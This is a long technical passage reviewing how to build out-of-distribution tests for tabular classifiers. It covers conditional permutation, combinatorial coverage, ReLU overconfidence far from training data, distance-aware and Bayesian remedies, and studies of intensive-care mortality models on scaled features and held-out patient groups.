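Hooker and Mentch recommend two kinds of remedy. One is to remove or shuffle the feature in the training data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy is lost. This avoids extrapolation but requires at least one more training run per feature. The other is *conditional permutation*, which replaces each value with one drawn from the feature's distribution given the other features in the row. It needs no retraining, but it requires an estimate of that conditional distribution. Hooker and Mentch calculated the distribution exactly for their simulated data, but they note that this is very rarely possible.

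Conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests, uses the forest's splits to divide the rows into groups and shuffles the column within each group. In the table of four people, shuffling status only among people of similar age would leave the table unchanged, because the two children would swap "at school" for "at school" and the two adults would keep their own status. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, add a threshold that makes the shuffle more or less restricted, so a tester could in principle also use it to adjust how unusual the new rows are.

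Both remedies require a lot of computation on large tables. Foote and Krizanc (2025) report in *TRIP* that conditional permutation works well up to about 500 rows but becomes computationally intractable as the sample grows. They propose a check that takes less computation and tests whether a shuffle causes extrapolation. They add a column of random numbers before training a forest. After training, they shuffle each column in turn and measure how far the shuffled rows lie from the training rows in the same boxes. If shuffling a feature moves rows farther than shuffling the random column does, the forest is extrapolating. For two features with a correlation of 0.75, the p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while for independent features the median was well above 0.5.

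The check also flagged a pair of features that lie on a circle. These features depend on each other completely but have zero correlation, so the Mahalanobis distance would not catch this. It would be 0 for a shuffled row at the centre of the circle, where no real row can be. The check stops working when there are many features and few rows, because all distances become similar.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to conditional permutation for a different reason. When two features are closely correlated, each can largely replace the other, so conditional methods give both a low importance even if the model relies heavily on them. Zhu and Apley consider this as concerning as extrapolation. They also note that a correlation in the training data may later break, for instance when someone starts to control the two features independently.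 An OOD test with a broken correlation represents this situation, in which the model's direct reliance on each feature matters more than the unique information the feature carried in the training data.

### Shuffling residuals after a Gaussian transformation

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes three ways of keeping new rows close to the data. The one with the best results works as follows:

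1. Replace each value with its *normal score*, the value that a standard normal variable has at the same percentile.
2. Predict the chosen feature's score from the scores of the other features, and record the *residual*, the part that the prediction misses.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to the original units through the percentiles.

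When the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the predicted second score for a row at (2, 2) is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Residuals have a standard deviation of 0.44, so nearly all new second scores fall between about 0.9 and 2.7. Reaching (2, −2) would require a residual of −3.8, almost nine standard deviations from zero.

If a Gaussian copula describes the features, the new rows provably follow the same distribution as the original ones, but this is a strong assumption. For the features on a circle, the best prediction of one from the other is always zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. The residual is therefore the whole value, so the method is the same as the unrestricted shuffle it was meant to replace.

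Another strategy in the paper applies the same transformation to *knockoffs*, artificial features that imitate the joint distribution of the real ones. The last strategy moves each value only to the ends of a short interval around it. The paper derives two importance indices from these small moves. In the ten-feature simulation, one index was far from the true values, and the other gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, as if x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated. The true conditional importance of x₁ and x₂ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Shuffled residuals and knockoffs came close to these values for the linear regression and the neural network, with more variation for the forest.

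The largest distortion was in the Boston Housing data, which has 506 entries with 13 features each. The model was a linear regression with interaction terms, so linear models do not always avoid the distortion.

| Feature | Unrestricted shuffle | Shuffled residuals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of land with large lots | about 220 | 0.72 |
| Crime rate | about 95 | 0.65 |

House prices in the data have a variance of about 84, so a rise of 220 in squared error means the regression did much worse on the shuffled rows than if it had always guessed the average price. Yet it was the most accurate of the three models on real test data. Shuffling had much less effect on the random forest, which was the least accurate on the real data.

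The importance of large lots was 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with shuffled residuals. The two methods should agree if the Gaussian copula assumption holds, so the gap suggests that it does not hold for these data or that one of the estimates is poor.

### Why a perfect conditional sample is no test

For someone building OOD inputs, a conditional sampler has an awkward property. Keep the other features of a real row, written x₋ⱼ, and draw a new value for feature j from its true conditional distribution. The new row then has the density

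$$p(x_{-j})\;p(x_j \mid x_{-j}) = p(x),$$

which is the training distribution again. The rows are realistic because they are in-distribution. Every detector would have an expected AUROC of 50% on them, and a higher figure would only reveal errors in the sampler. An unrestricted shuffle gives p(x₋ⱼ) p(xⱼ) instead, which differs from p(x) whenever the feature depends on the others, but nothing keeps its rows possible.

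To get a combination that is both realistic and new, a tester therefore has to decide what the model will not see in training. Valentin's procedure does this by removing all examples that match a chosen one in two features. The tester can also look for combinations already missing from the training set and collect real examples of them.

### Listing the missing combinations

*Combinatorial coverage* is a measure from software testing that helps with this choice. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset D:

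$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|},$$

where D_t is the set of combinations in the data and U_t the set of all valid ones. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give a small example with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
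| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three two-valued features form three pairs with four possible combinations each, or 12 in total. Ten appear, so the coverage is 83%. The two missing combinations are hair without live birth and ocean without live birth. Both exist in nature, since a platypus has hair and lays eggs, and a cod lays eggs in the sea.

Not every missing combination is as useful. If we group the ages in the table of four people into children, adults up to 65 and older people, three of the nine combinations of age group and status appear. The six missing ones include an employed 70-year-old and a retired child. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which of the six are valid.

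Continuous features also have to be divided into bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. For the two features with a correlation of 0.9, splitting each at zero gives four combinations. A thousand rows will almost certainly contain all four, so coverage is 100% even though nothing in the data resembles (2, −2). Cutting each feature at −1.5 and 1.5 instead gives nine combinations, and two are missing from the data, including the one that contains (2, −2).

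A combination can also be partly familiar. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) examines tasks with three components and counts how many of a new task's three pairs occurred in training. Small training sets led to poor results on new tasks even when every component was familiar. The number of familiar pairs helped explain success beyond the effect of training-set size. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model may not learn a combination from a single occurrence, so some combinations that count as covered may still be new to the model in practice.

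Cody and colleagues tested whether missing pairs predict errors. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by its digit, whether the digit contains a closed loop, its average brightness, and its region in a compressed representation of the images. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% when all of an image's pairs occurred in training and 18% when at least one did not. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%. Part of this gap may come from the choice of features. A 4 in a region where training had no 4s may look like another digit, and they found no correlation between coverage and error without the region feature. They measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the network's uncertainty rose on the same images.

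Lanus and Freeman describe a more controlled experiment that creates the gap deliberately. The procedure is to leave one combination out of training, train a model from scratch with the size of the training set held constant, and compare its performance on test examples with and without that combination. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides with the same title as the paper by Cody and colleagues, report results for detecting aircraft in satellite images. Omissions involving the biome (p = 0.0002), the hour of day (p = 0.003) and the image resolution (p = 0.03) made a significant difference to precision, the share of detections that are correct, while those involving the camera angle did not (p = 0.64). Because five attributes were tested, a cautious threshold would be 0.01 rather than 0.05, and only the biome and the hour of day meet it.

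## Why a classifier can grow more confident far from its data

A model may be confident about a combination of features even if testers left that combination out of training. For one very common family of neural networks, confidence provably rises towards 100% along almost every straight line leading away from the data. This explains why scaling a single measurement far beyond its normal range can produce a more confident prediction than any real patient's data. It explains much less about recombinations, which can have ordinary values for every feature.

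### Logits, softmax and ReLU

A *logit* is one of the raw outputs, one per class, that softmax turns into probabilities. With logits f₁ to f_K, class k has the probability

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r}}.$$

The class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, we can therefore use a single logit z, the first class's logit minus the second's, and the first class has probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 0.50, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. Confidence here means the probability of the more likely class.

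The network computes its logits in layers, each of which takes weighted sums, adds constants and applies a simple function to the results. One widely used function is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with one feature and two such units:

$$z(x) = \max(0,\, x+0.5) + \max(0,\, x-0.5).$$

The logit is 0 when x is below −0.5, x + 0.5 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, and 2x when x is above 0.5. Its graph has three straight pieces, and the outer two continue forever. Suppose the training data lie between −1 and 1. At x = 1 the logit is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. At x = 10 the logit is 20 and the confidence is within about 2 billionths of 1, although there are no training data nearby. Everywhere below −0.5, the confidence stays at 0.50.

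More data from the same range would not change this. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that training data determine where a network's pieces meet, and that nothing forces the network's function to bend again beyond the edge of the data.

### Following a straight line out of the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the general result. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. The line must therefore run out of new regions and stay in the last one forever. Multiplying an input x by a large enough factor α then gives

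$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where v_k contains the weights for class k in that last region. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead at a constant rate, and softmax turns its growing lead into a probability that tends to 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in a region. The example network breaks this condition on its left side, where both classes have the same slope. The theorem also holds only for almost every x, since two classes can tie for the steepest slope along a few exceptional lines. It covers networks with convolutional and residual layers, the usual components of image classifiers. *Temperature scaling*, a calibration method that divides every logit by a constant, only slows the rise in confidence. Dividing by 2 still leaves a confidence of 0.99995 at x = 10.

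Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, to see how far out the effect begins. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when they clipped the enlarged values to that range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

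### Scaling one feature, averaging several models

Random replacement often changes only one column of a table. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) adapts the argument to this case by scaling one feature and keeping the others fixed, partly to explain earlier failures on intensive care data. The main condition is that no feature has a weight of zero for any class in the region where the input ends up. For the confidence to tend to 1, the scaled feature's weights must also differ between the classes.

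The second condition matters because, without it, raising a feature can leave the probabilities unchanged. If the two classes have logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, raising x₁ raises both equally, and the probability of the first class stays at 1/(1 + e^(−2x₂)). This probability still responds to x₂, which contradicts a step in Ulmer and Cinà's proof. They state under the first condition alone that the probabilities eventually stop responding to small changes in any feature. Assuming the second condition throughout fixes the proof.

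The theorem covers four uncertainty scores: the maximum class probability, the entropy of the average prediction, the mutual information, and the variance of the members' probabilities. Each score converges to a fixed value for single networks, ensembles, and *Monte Carlo dropout*, which runs one network many times, randomly switching off different units each time.

The fixed value can be an uncertain one. If an ensemble chooses between two classes and every member's confidence tends to 1, each member eventually gives a probability of almost 0 or 1, so the score depends only on how the members split. If all five members of an ensemble agree, the entropy is 0. If they split four to one, the average probability is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.72 bits, all of it mutual information. An ensemble therefore detects an extreme input value only if some of its members happen to extrapolate towards opposite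 classes, and making the value more extreme eventually has no further effect on the score.

Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this with points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. A single network had large open-ended areas of constant certainty, separated by uncertain bands along the *decision boundary*, where the network gives the two classes equal probability. Dropout and an ordinary ensemble also had such areas, but they were less apparent in an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members. The proof does not cover categorical features or the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

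*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on two overlapping classes spread in circles around a centre. Most of the data lay within 30 units of the centre, and the test points lay 80 to 120 or 700 to 1,000 units away. Most of the neural methods, including ensembles and dropout, gave one class a probability of about 1 with an uncertainty of about 0. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions depend on nearby data, gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty. Replacing the ReLU with a bounded function helped only sometimes.

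The extreme probabilities may have been right, because the formula that Grefsrud and colleagues used to generate the data also makes one class almost certain at those distances. They object that the uncertainty didn't reflect the lack of data. In a further test, they made the two classes identical, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the probabilities from ensembles and dropout varied greatly with the training settings and the direction.

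### Features that always agreed

For a recombination, the decision boundary matters more than the distance. Take the two features with a correlation of 0.9 again, and four classifiers that each use a different logit:

| Logit | Confidence at (2, 2) | Confidence at (2, −2) | Confidence at (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.98 | 0.50 | above 0.9999 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |
| 2x₁ | 0.98 | 0.98 | above 0.9999 |
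| 2x₂ | 0.98 | 0.98, for the other class | 0.50 |

The point (2, −2) is equally unlike the training data of all four classifiers. It lies exactly on the first classifier's boundary, so that classifier's confidence is 0.50, and would still be 0.50 at (20, −20). The second classifier's boundary runs along the length of the data cloud, and (2, −2) is far to one side of it. That classifier is much more confident about (2, −2) than about nearly all of its training rows, 19 in 20 of which get a confidence below 0.71.

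The classifiers with logits x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ make similar predictions on the training data, because x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal there. At (2, −2), their logits are 0, 4 and −4. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the general point that infinitely many processes can match the data in a training range to within any tolerance and still differ arbitrarily outside it.

An extreme value therefore tests how a model extrapolates along a direction, and a recombination tests how it weighs features that always agreed in training. Success on one doesn't imply success on the other. For example, the classifier with logit x₁ + x₂ is uncertain at (2, −2) and almost certain at (10, 0), while the one with logit 2x₂ does the opposite.

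Ensembles can help if their members weigh the features differently. An ensemble of three classifiers with logits x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ has a mutual information of 0.58 bits at (2, −2) and zero at (2, 2). But if every member has learned x₁ + x₂, they all output 0.50 at (2, −2), so mutual information is zero there too, and the unfamiliar input can be detected only by the high entropy of the prediction.

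Real networks may often behave like the x₁ + x₂ classifier. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions usually moved towards the best guess a model could make without using the input. For a classifier, this guess is the overall frequency of each class, so confidence tends to fall. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs overlapping less with the directions of the later layers' weights, so that the network's constants determine the output. Similarly, (2, −2) is at right angles to the weights (1, 1), so the logit is zero.

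This doesn't contradict the theorem on straight lines, because Kang and colleagues rotated images, added noise or altered their style, but didn't enlarge them indefinitely. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network.

### Methods that lower confidence far away

*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) separates uncertainty due to closeness to the decision boundary from uncertainty due to distance from the training data. Its method, SNGP, accounts for both by using a Gaussian process as the network's output layer.

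The simplest distance-aware classifier is a *radial basis function* network, which builds each logit from bumps centred on the training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that its class probabilities become nearly equal far from the data. At distance r from the nearest example, two logits can differ by at most A e^(−γr²), where γ is larger for narrower bumps and A depends on the learned weights. This bound can also limit confidence on recombinations. In a thousand rows of the correlated pair, the nearest row to (2, −2) is typically about 1.9 away. With A = 10 and γ = 1, the logits there differ by at most 0.27, so the confidence cannot exceed 0.57. With wider bumps, at γ = 0.1, the logits can differ by up to about 7, which allows a confidence of 0.999.

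A distance that accounts for correlation is better suited to recombinations. *NeuralFoil* (2025), a model of the airflow around wing sections, includes a Mahalanobis term in the logit of its confidence score, so that confidence tends to zero in every direction away from the data. A term that subtracted a tenth of the squared distance would lower the logit by 0.4 at (2, 2), 8 at (2, −2) and 53 at (10, 0).

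The guarantee is weaker when distance or density is measured in an embedding. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem about methods that use the density of embeddings as evidence for a prediction. Under the theorem, the evidence tends to zero along almost every line out of the data if the rows of weights producing the embedding are independent. An embedding consisting only of x₁ + x₂ meets this condition, but it maps the recombination (2, −2) to 0, where the training data are densest, so the recombination would get as much evidence as the most typical training example.

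Another reply is to treat the weights as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace each fixed weight with a bell-shaped distribution, and show that doing this in the last layer is enough. For two classes, if the logit has mean m and variance s², the logit that determines the confidence is approximately

$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}.$$

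Far from the data, the logit's mean m and standard deviation s both grow in proportion to distance, so z, the logit adjusted for uncertainty, levels off. If the logit is 2x and its weight has a standard deviation of 1, the confidence is 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.96 at x = 10, and it stays at about 0.96 beyond that. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, which brings the confidence down to 0.50 in the limit.

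Accounting for uncertainty in the weights lowers confidence less on recombinations. Suppose the x₁ − x₂ classifier has learned its weights from 100 rows. With no prior preference for particular weights, the formula lowers its confidence at (2, −2) from 0.98 to about 0.93. With 1,000 rows, the confidence is back at 0.98 because the data determine the weights well. The method accounts for error in the weights, but not for the possibility that the linear relation fails where there are no data.

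*Layer normalisation*, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, also limits extrapolation. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded, however extreme the input. When they trained ordinary networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones, those with the layer explained 50% of the variance in a structural measurement, compared with 31% for those without. But a bounded logit can still be too large, since a logit of 8 gives a confidence of 0.9997. The bound also doesn't ensure that confidence falls at moderately distant points such as (2, −2).

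Changes to training can lower a classifier's confidence on chosen types of input. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible with ten classes, but it stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. The logit for this class grows with the square of the embedding's values, while the other logits grow only linearly, so it eventually exceeds them. The paper compares this method, PreLoad, with Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of other images, and with DDU, which measures the density of embeddings. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10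 networks. FPR95 here is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| Method | Noise multiplied by 10,000 | Other image datasets and ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 100% | 51.1% |
| Outlier Exposure | 100% | 11.7% |
| DDU | 0% | 38.0% |
| PreLoad | 0% | 6.0% |

Outlier Exposure did well on ordinary images but failed completely on the enlarged noise. DDU caught all the enlarged noise but accepted over a third of the ordinary images. PreLoad did well on both, but its proof covers only inputs far from the training data. Its result on ordinary images comes largely from training the extra class on 300,000 other images, so its performance on recombined familiar features probably depends on whether those images included anything similar.

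## Intensive care patients: scaled measurements and held-out groups

In 2020, a group at the Amsterdam company Pacmed tested models that predict death in intensive care. They corrupted test data by multiplying one feature at a time by a large fixed factor, and they also held whole groups of patients out of training. Most of the models became more confident on the corrupted data, while their confidence barely changed on the held-out patients. Ulmer and Cinà later adapted the proof to explain the rising confidence. Later work has largely solved the problem with corrupted measurements but not the one with new patient groups.

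Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti introduced these tests in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (2020). They objected that Ovadia and colleagues had tested uncertainty on only one tabular dataset, and had shifted it by randomly flipping categorical values. They argued that a new group of patients is likely to show a "novel combination of features", because bodily functions interact and care protocols change. Ulmer and colleagues made the same argument and extended the tests later that year.

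### Data and models

Ulmer and colleagues used two public American databases, MIMIC-III from one hospital in Boston and eICU from many hospitals. They kept only stays of at least 48 hours, which left 21,139 from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU. About 13% of the patients died in hospital. The task was to predict these deaths from the first 48 hours of data.

The inputs came from series of measurements of 14 clinical variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure, temperature and coma scores. The researchers took seven windows of each series (all of it, and the first and last 10%, 25% and 50%) and computed six statistics for each window: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skewness and number of measurements. This gave 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features, which they standardised.

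The classifiers were logistic regression, ordinary neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, three kinds of ensemble, and *Bayes-by-Backprop*, which learns a distribution for every weight. All except Bayes-by-Backprop predicted death with an AUROC of 82 to 85%. For comparison, two other models learned only what typical patients look like. One was an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an input and reconstructs it. The reconstruction error is the uncertainty score because it should be larger for unfamiliar inputs. The other was probabilistic principal component analysis, a simpler linear method.

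Because so few patients die, most predicted risks are below 50%, and in that range a single classifier's uncertainty, measured as entropy, rises with its predicted risk. A 2% risk of death has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and a 30% risk has 0.88 bits. A new group of patients can therefore look unfamiliar merely because they are sicker, or familiar because they are healthier.

### Multiplying one feature

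For the corruption test, Ulmer and colleagues chose one of the 588 features at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every patient in the test set. They used AUROC to measure how well each uncertainty score separated the altered patients from the originals, and averaged the results over 100 features. For most classifiers, AUROC fell as the factor increased, when it should have risen, and ended far below 50% regardless of the uncertainty score.

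The autoencoder and its linear counterpart were exceptions, as expected. Bayes-by-Backprop and the *anchored* ensemble, which pulls each member's weights towards a different random point, were also exceptions. The anchored ensemble's success fits the earlier argument that an ensemble detects an extreme value only if its members extrapolate towards different classes. Bayes-by-Backprop's success is less encouraging, since it predicted death with an AUROC of only 61 to 63% and the researchers suspect that its members disagreed because they had not learned the task well.

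The altered patient records are odder than records with real recording errors. Suppose the chosen feature is mean heart rate over the full 48 hours. Multiplying it can raise it above the maximum heart rate, which has not changed. A faulty sensor would instead change several of the 42 heart-rate features together. A program could catch the contradiction by checking that no mean exceeds its maximum.

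Some of the altered patients still have ordinary values. Multiplying a standardised value of 0.2 by 10 gives only 2, and a value of exactly 0 never changes. If a feature is roughly normally distributed, about one patient in five stays within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean after this change. Even a very good detector should therefore miss some patients at this factor.

Meijerink and colleagues, who had found the same rise in confidence with factors of 10 and 1,000, partly defend the classifiers. They argue that although nobody has a body temperature of 100 °C, a model that has learned that risk rises with temperature can reasonably predict an extremely high risk there. They add that software could deal with abnormal values before the model receives them. Their defence of the prediction works only if the number reflects the patient's condition. If 100 is a typing error, the real temperature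 may be normal and the confident prediction of death wrong.

### Patients left out of training

Held-out groups avoid these problems because the patients are real. Ulmer and colleagues held out one group at a time and tested whether uncertainty was higher for its patients. They worked with medical professionals to choose groups based on sex, ethnicity, type of admission and diagnoses such as epilepsy, kidney failure and thyroid disorders.

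Every model, this time including the autoencoder, missed nearly all of the groups. The exception was a group of newborns in MIMIC-III, who differed significantly from the other patients in 70% of the features. (The paper also describes a filter for patients aged 18 and over, so it is unclear how newborns got into the data.) A warning would have been useful for this group, because the models ranked the newborns' risk of death with an AUROC of only 34 to 52%.

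Emergency admissions are a more troubling case. They make up 87% of the MIMIC-III data, so holding them out left mostly planned admissions to learn from. Most of the models then predicted deaths among emergency patients with an AUROC of 71 to 75%, well below the usual 84 or 85%. Yet the models' uncertainty scores distinguished these patients from familiar ones barely better than chance. When planned admissions were held out instead, the same models reached an AUROC of 86 to 88% on them, so there was less need to flag those patients as unfamiliar.

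Meijerink and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using the same database. Their ensembles gave emergency admissions higher uncertainty and planned admissions lower uncertainty than ordinary test patients. In most groups, higher uncertainty went with worse predictions, which they consider probably the most important thing to get right. The two studies disagree about emergency admissions, possibly because Meijerink and colleagues gave deaths extra weight in training. This changes which patients have predicted risks close to 50%, and therefore the highest entropy.

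The third test used all of eICU as the out-of-distribution data for models trained on MIMIC-III, and vice versa. The two models of typical patients were best at detecting the out-of-distribution patients. The two databases were almost completely separate in a two-dimensional map of the features, but most of the classifiers predicted deaths in the other database at least as well as in their own, with an AUROC of 84 to 91%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar patients would have rejected all of these predictions.

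### More detectors, and a transformer

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) repeated the tests with newer versions of the databases, including 54,826 eICU patients. They compared seven models of typical patients with 17 detectors that can be added to a trained classifier. The classifiers were a plain network, a *ResNet*, which adds shortcuts between layers, and a *transformer*, which uses attention to relate an input's features to each other.

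The table shows some of their AUROC results for models trained on eICU. For the ethnicity test, the training patients were Caucasian and the new patients were not. For the age test, the training patients were over 70 and the new patients were younger. The flow model transforms the data into a normal distribution, which lets it calculate how probable each patient is.

| Detector | One feature ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | MIMIC-IV patients | Ethnicity | Age |
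|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, plain network | 40.5% | 27.1% | 14.2% | 51.2% | 47.1% | 46.3% |
| Softmax confidence, transformer | 50.9% | 55.8% | 71.3% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, ResNet embedding | 74.4% | 88.9% | 91.3% | 96.9% | 58.4% | 51.6% |
| Autoencoder | 80.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 96.5% | 55.1% | 50.0% |
| Flow model | 70.2% | 82.1% | 87.7% | 100.0% | 61.1% | 49.7% |

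Success on scaled features did not carry over to patient groups. The autoencoder ranked patients with a feature multiplied by 1,000 above ordinary ones 90% of the time, but it was exactly at chance for younger patients. The flow model separated the MIMIC-IV patients perfectly but also failed on age. A tester who had run only the tests in the first four columns would have concluded that several of these detectors work well on unfamiliar patients.

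The plain network's AUROC was 14.2%, which means it was more confident about the altered patient in about 86% of pairs. A detector that flagged unusually *high* confidence would have done nearly as well as the autoencoder on these inputs. It would not have helped with the age groups, where flagging either high or low confidence performed close to chance.

The best detectors level off at around 90%, even at a scaling factor of 1,000. The zeros mentioned above might explain this. If a fifth of the altered values were zero and therefore unchanged, a detector that caught all the others would score 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%.

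The transformer's softmax confidence became a better detector as the scaling factor grew, whereas the ResNet's AUROC fell to 16.8%, almost as low as the plain network's. Among models trained on MIMIC-IV, the transformer's confidence separated eICU patients with an AUROC of 66.1%, compared with 13.4% for the plain network's. But the transformer was still near chance when the factor was 10. In a small two-dimensional example, its confidence fell in some directions away from the data and rose in others.

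Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, attribute the difference to the proof's assumption that the network is made of linear pieces, since attention is not piecewise linear. They also propose a correction for networks that meet the proof's assumptions. If the last layer is linear and confidence tends to 100% as a feature grows, at least one value in the layer before it must grow without limit. The correction therefore sets a threshold 10% above the 99.9th percentile of that layer's values for ordinary patients and adds any excess to the uncertainty score.

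This correction raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 13.2% to 93.6% for a ResNet trained on eICU when a feature was multiplied by 1,000. For the transformer, which had less to correct, the AUROC rose only from 71.7% to 73.5%. The correction also helped with swapped databases. It would probably do little for most held-out groups, because a new combination of ordinary values doesn't necessarily produce an extreme value inside the network.

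### Whether the groups can be told apart

Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their poor results on patient groups might be due to a large overlap with the training patients. If younger and older patients had exactly the same distribution of measurements, chance-level detection (50%) would be the correct result.

A group that differs significantly in many features is not guaranteed to be detectable. In eICU, planned admissions differed significantly from the remaining patients in 81% of the features, a higher share than for newborns in MIMIC-III, yet the models could not detect them. Ulmer and colleagues plotted these patients and found them scattered among the others.

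Both findings are possible because significance depends on the number of patients. The eICU training set contained about 26,650 stays, of which 17% were planned. With groups this large, a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations is significant at the 1% level the researchers used. A detector using one normally distributed feature with that difference would reach an AUROC of only 51%. Hundreds of small differences could add up to a large one, but that is less likely when 42 features describe the same heart rate.

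The best detector's result gives a rough lower limit on how far two groups can be separated. For younger patients in eICU, every detector that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried, on every network, had an AUROC between 44 and 52%, plausibly because the groups overlap. Overlap cannot explain all the results for MIMIC-IV, where the researchers trained models on patients first admitted to the cardiovascular unit and tested them on patients from other units. The classifier missed a difference between these groups. A variational autoencoder, which represents each input as a distribution, separated them with an AUROC of 79.7%, but the plain network's softmax confidence reached only 66.0%.

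The groups may differ even if every detector has an AUROC of 50% or less. Suppose a measurement has a mean of 0 in both the training patients and a new group, but a standard deviation of 1 in the training patients and 0.5 in the new group. The new patients then tend to be closer to the mean, so a detector based on distance from the mean would have an AUROC of about 30%. Someone who knew about the new group could reverse the score and reach about 70%, but the training patients alone give no reason to reverse it.

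A tester can check for overlap more directly by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using labelled patients from both. If the classifier also fails to separate them, the uncertainty scores probably should not have differed between the groups. If it succeeds, the scores failed to detect a real difference, though that difference may not have made the predictions of death any worse.

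### Whether the models could see the splitting variable

A held-out group is a recombination only if its values are familiar. If women are held out of training and the model receives sex as an input, the test patients have a value that never occurs in training. The same is true of age if all the training patients are over 70 and the held-out patients are younger. A rule that checked only this variable would score 100%, so a detector that scored 50% would have failed a very easy test.

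The two studies differ on this point. Ulmer and colleagues used only features derived from the 14 clinical variables, so age, sex, ethnicity and type of admission were not inputs. Their models could detect a held-out group only through its measurements. Most of the groups are therefore natural recombinations in the loose sense, with largely familiar values in proportions that may be new. Nobody checked that each patient's combination was absent from training.

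Azizmalayeri and colleagues list age, sex and ethnicity among their eICU variables, and type of admission and first care unit among their MIMIC-IV variables. They do not describe removing the variable used to split the patients. If it stayed in, the held-out groups partly test the detection of unfamiliar values, and the results are worse than they look.

The near-chance scores can't be used to tell whether it did, because one feature among about 590 has little influence on a distance or a reconstruction error. For standardised features, the squared distance between two random patients is about 2 per feature, or 1,180 in total. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, a difference in sex adds 1. A detector could receive a value absent from its training data and still give almost the same score. Future tests could avoid this ambiguity by reporting results both with and without the splitting variable among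 the inputs.

### Tabular foundation models in 2026

Much recent work on tables uses *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained on many other tables. Given a labelled table as context, such a model predicts labels for new rows without further training. Most evaluations of these models under changed conditions measure how good the predictions are, not whether the model's uncertainty rises.

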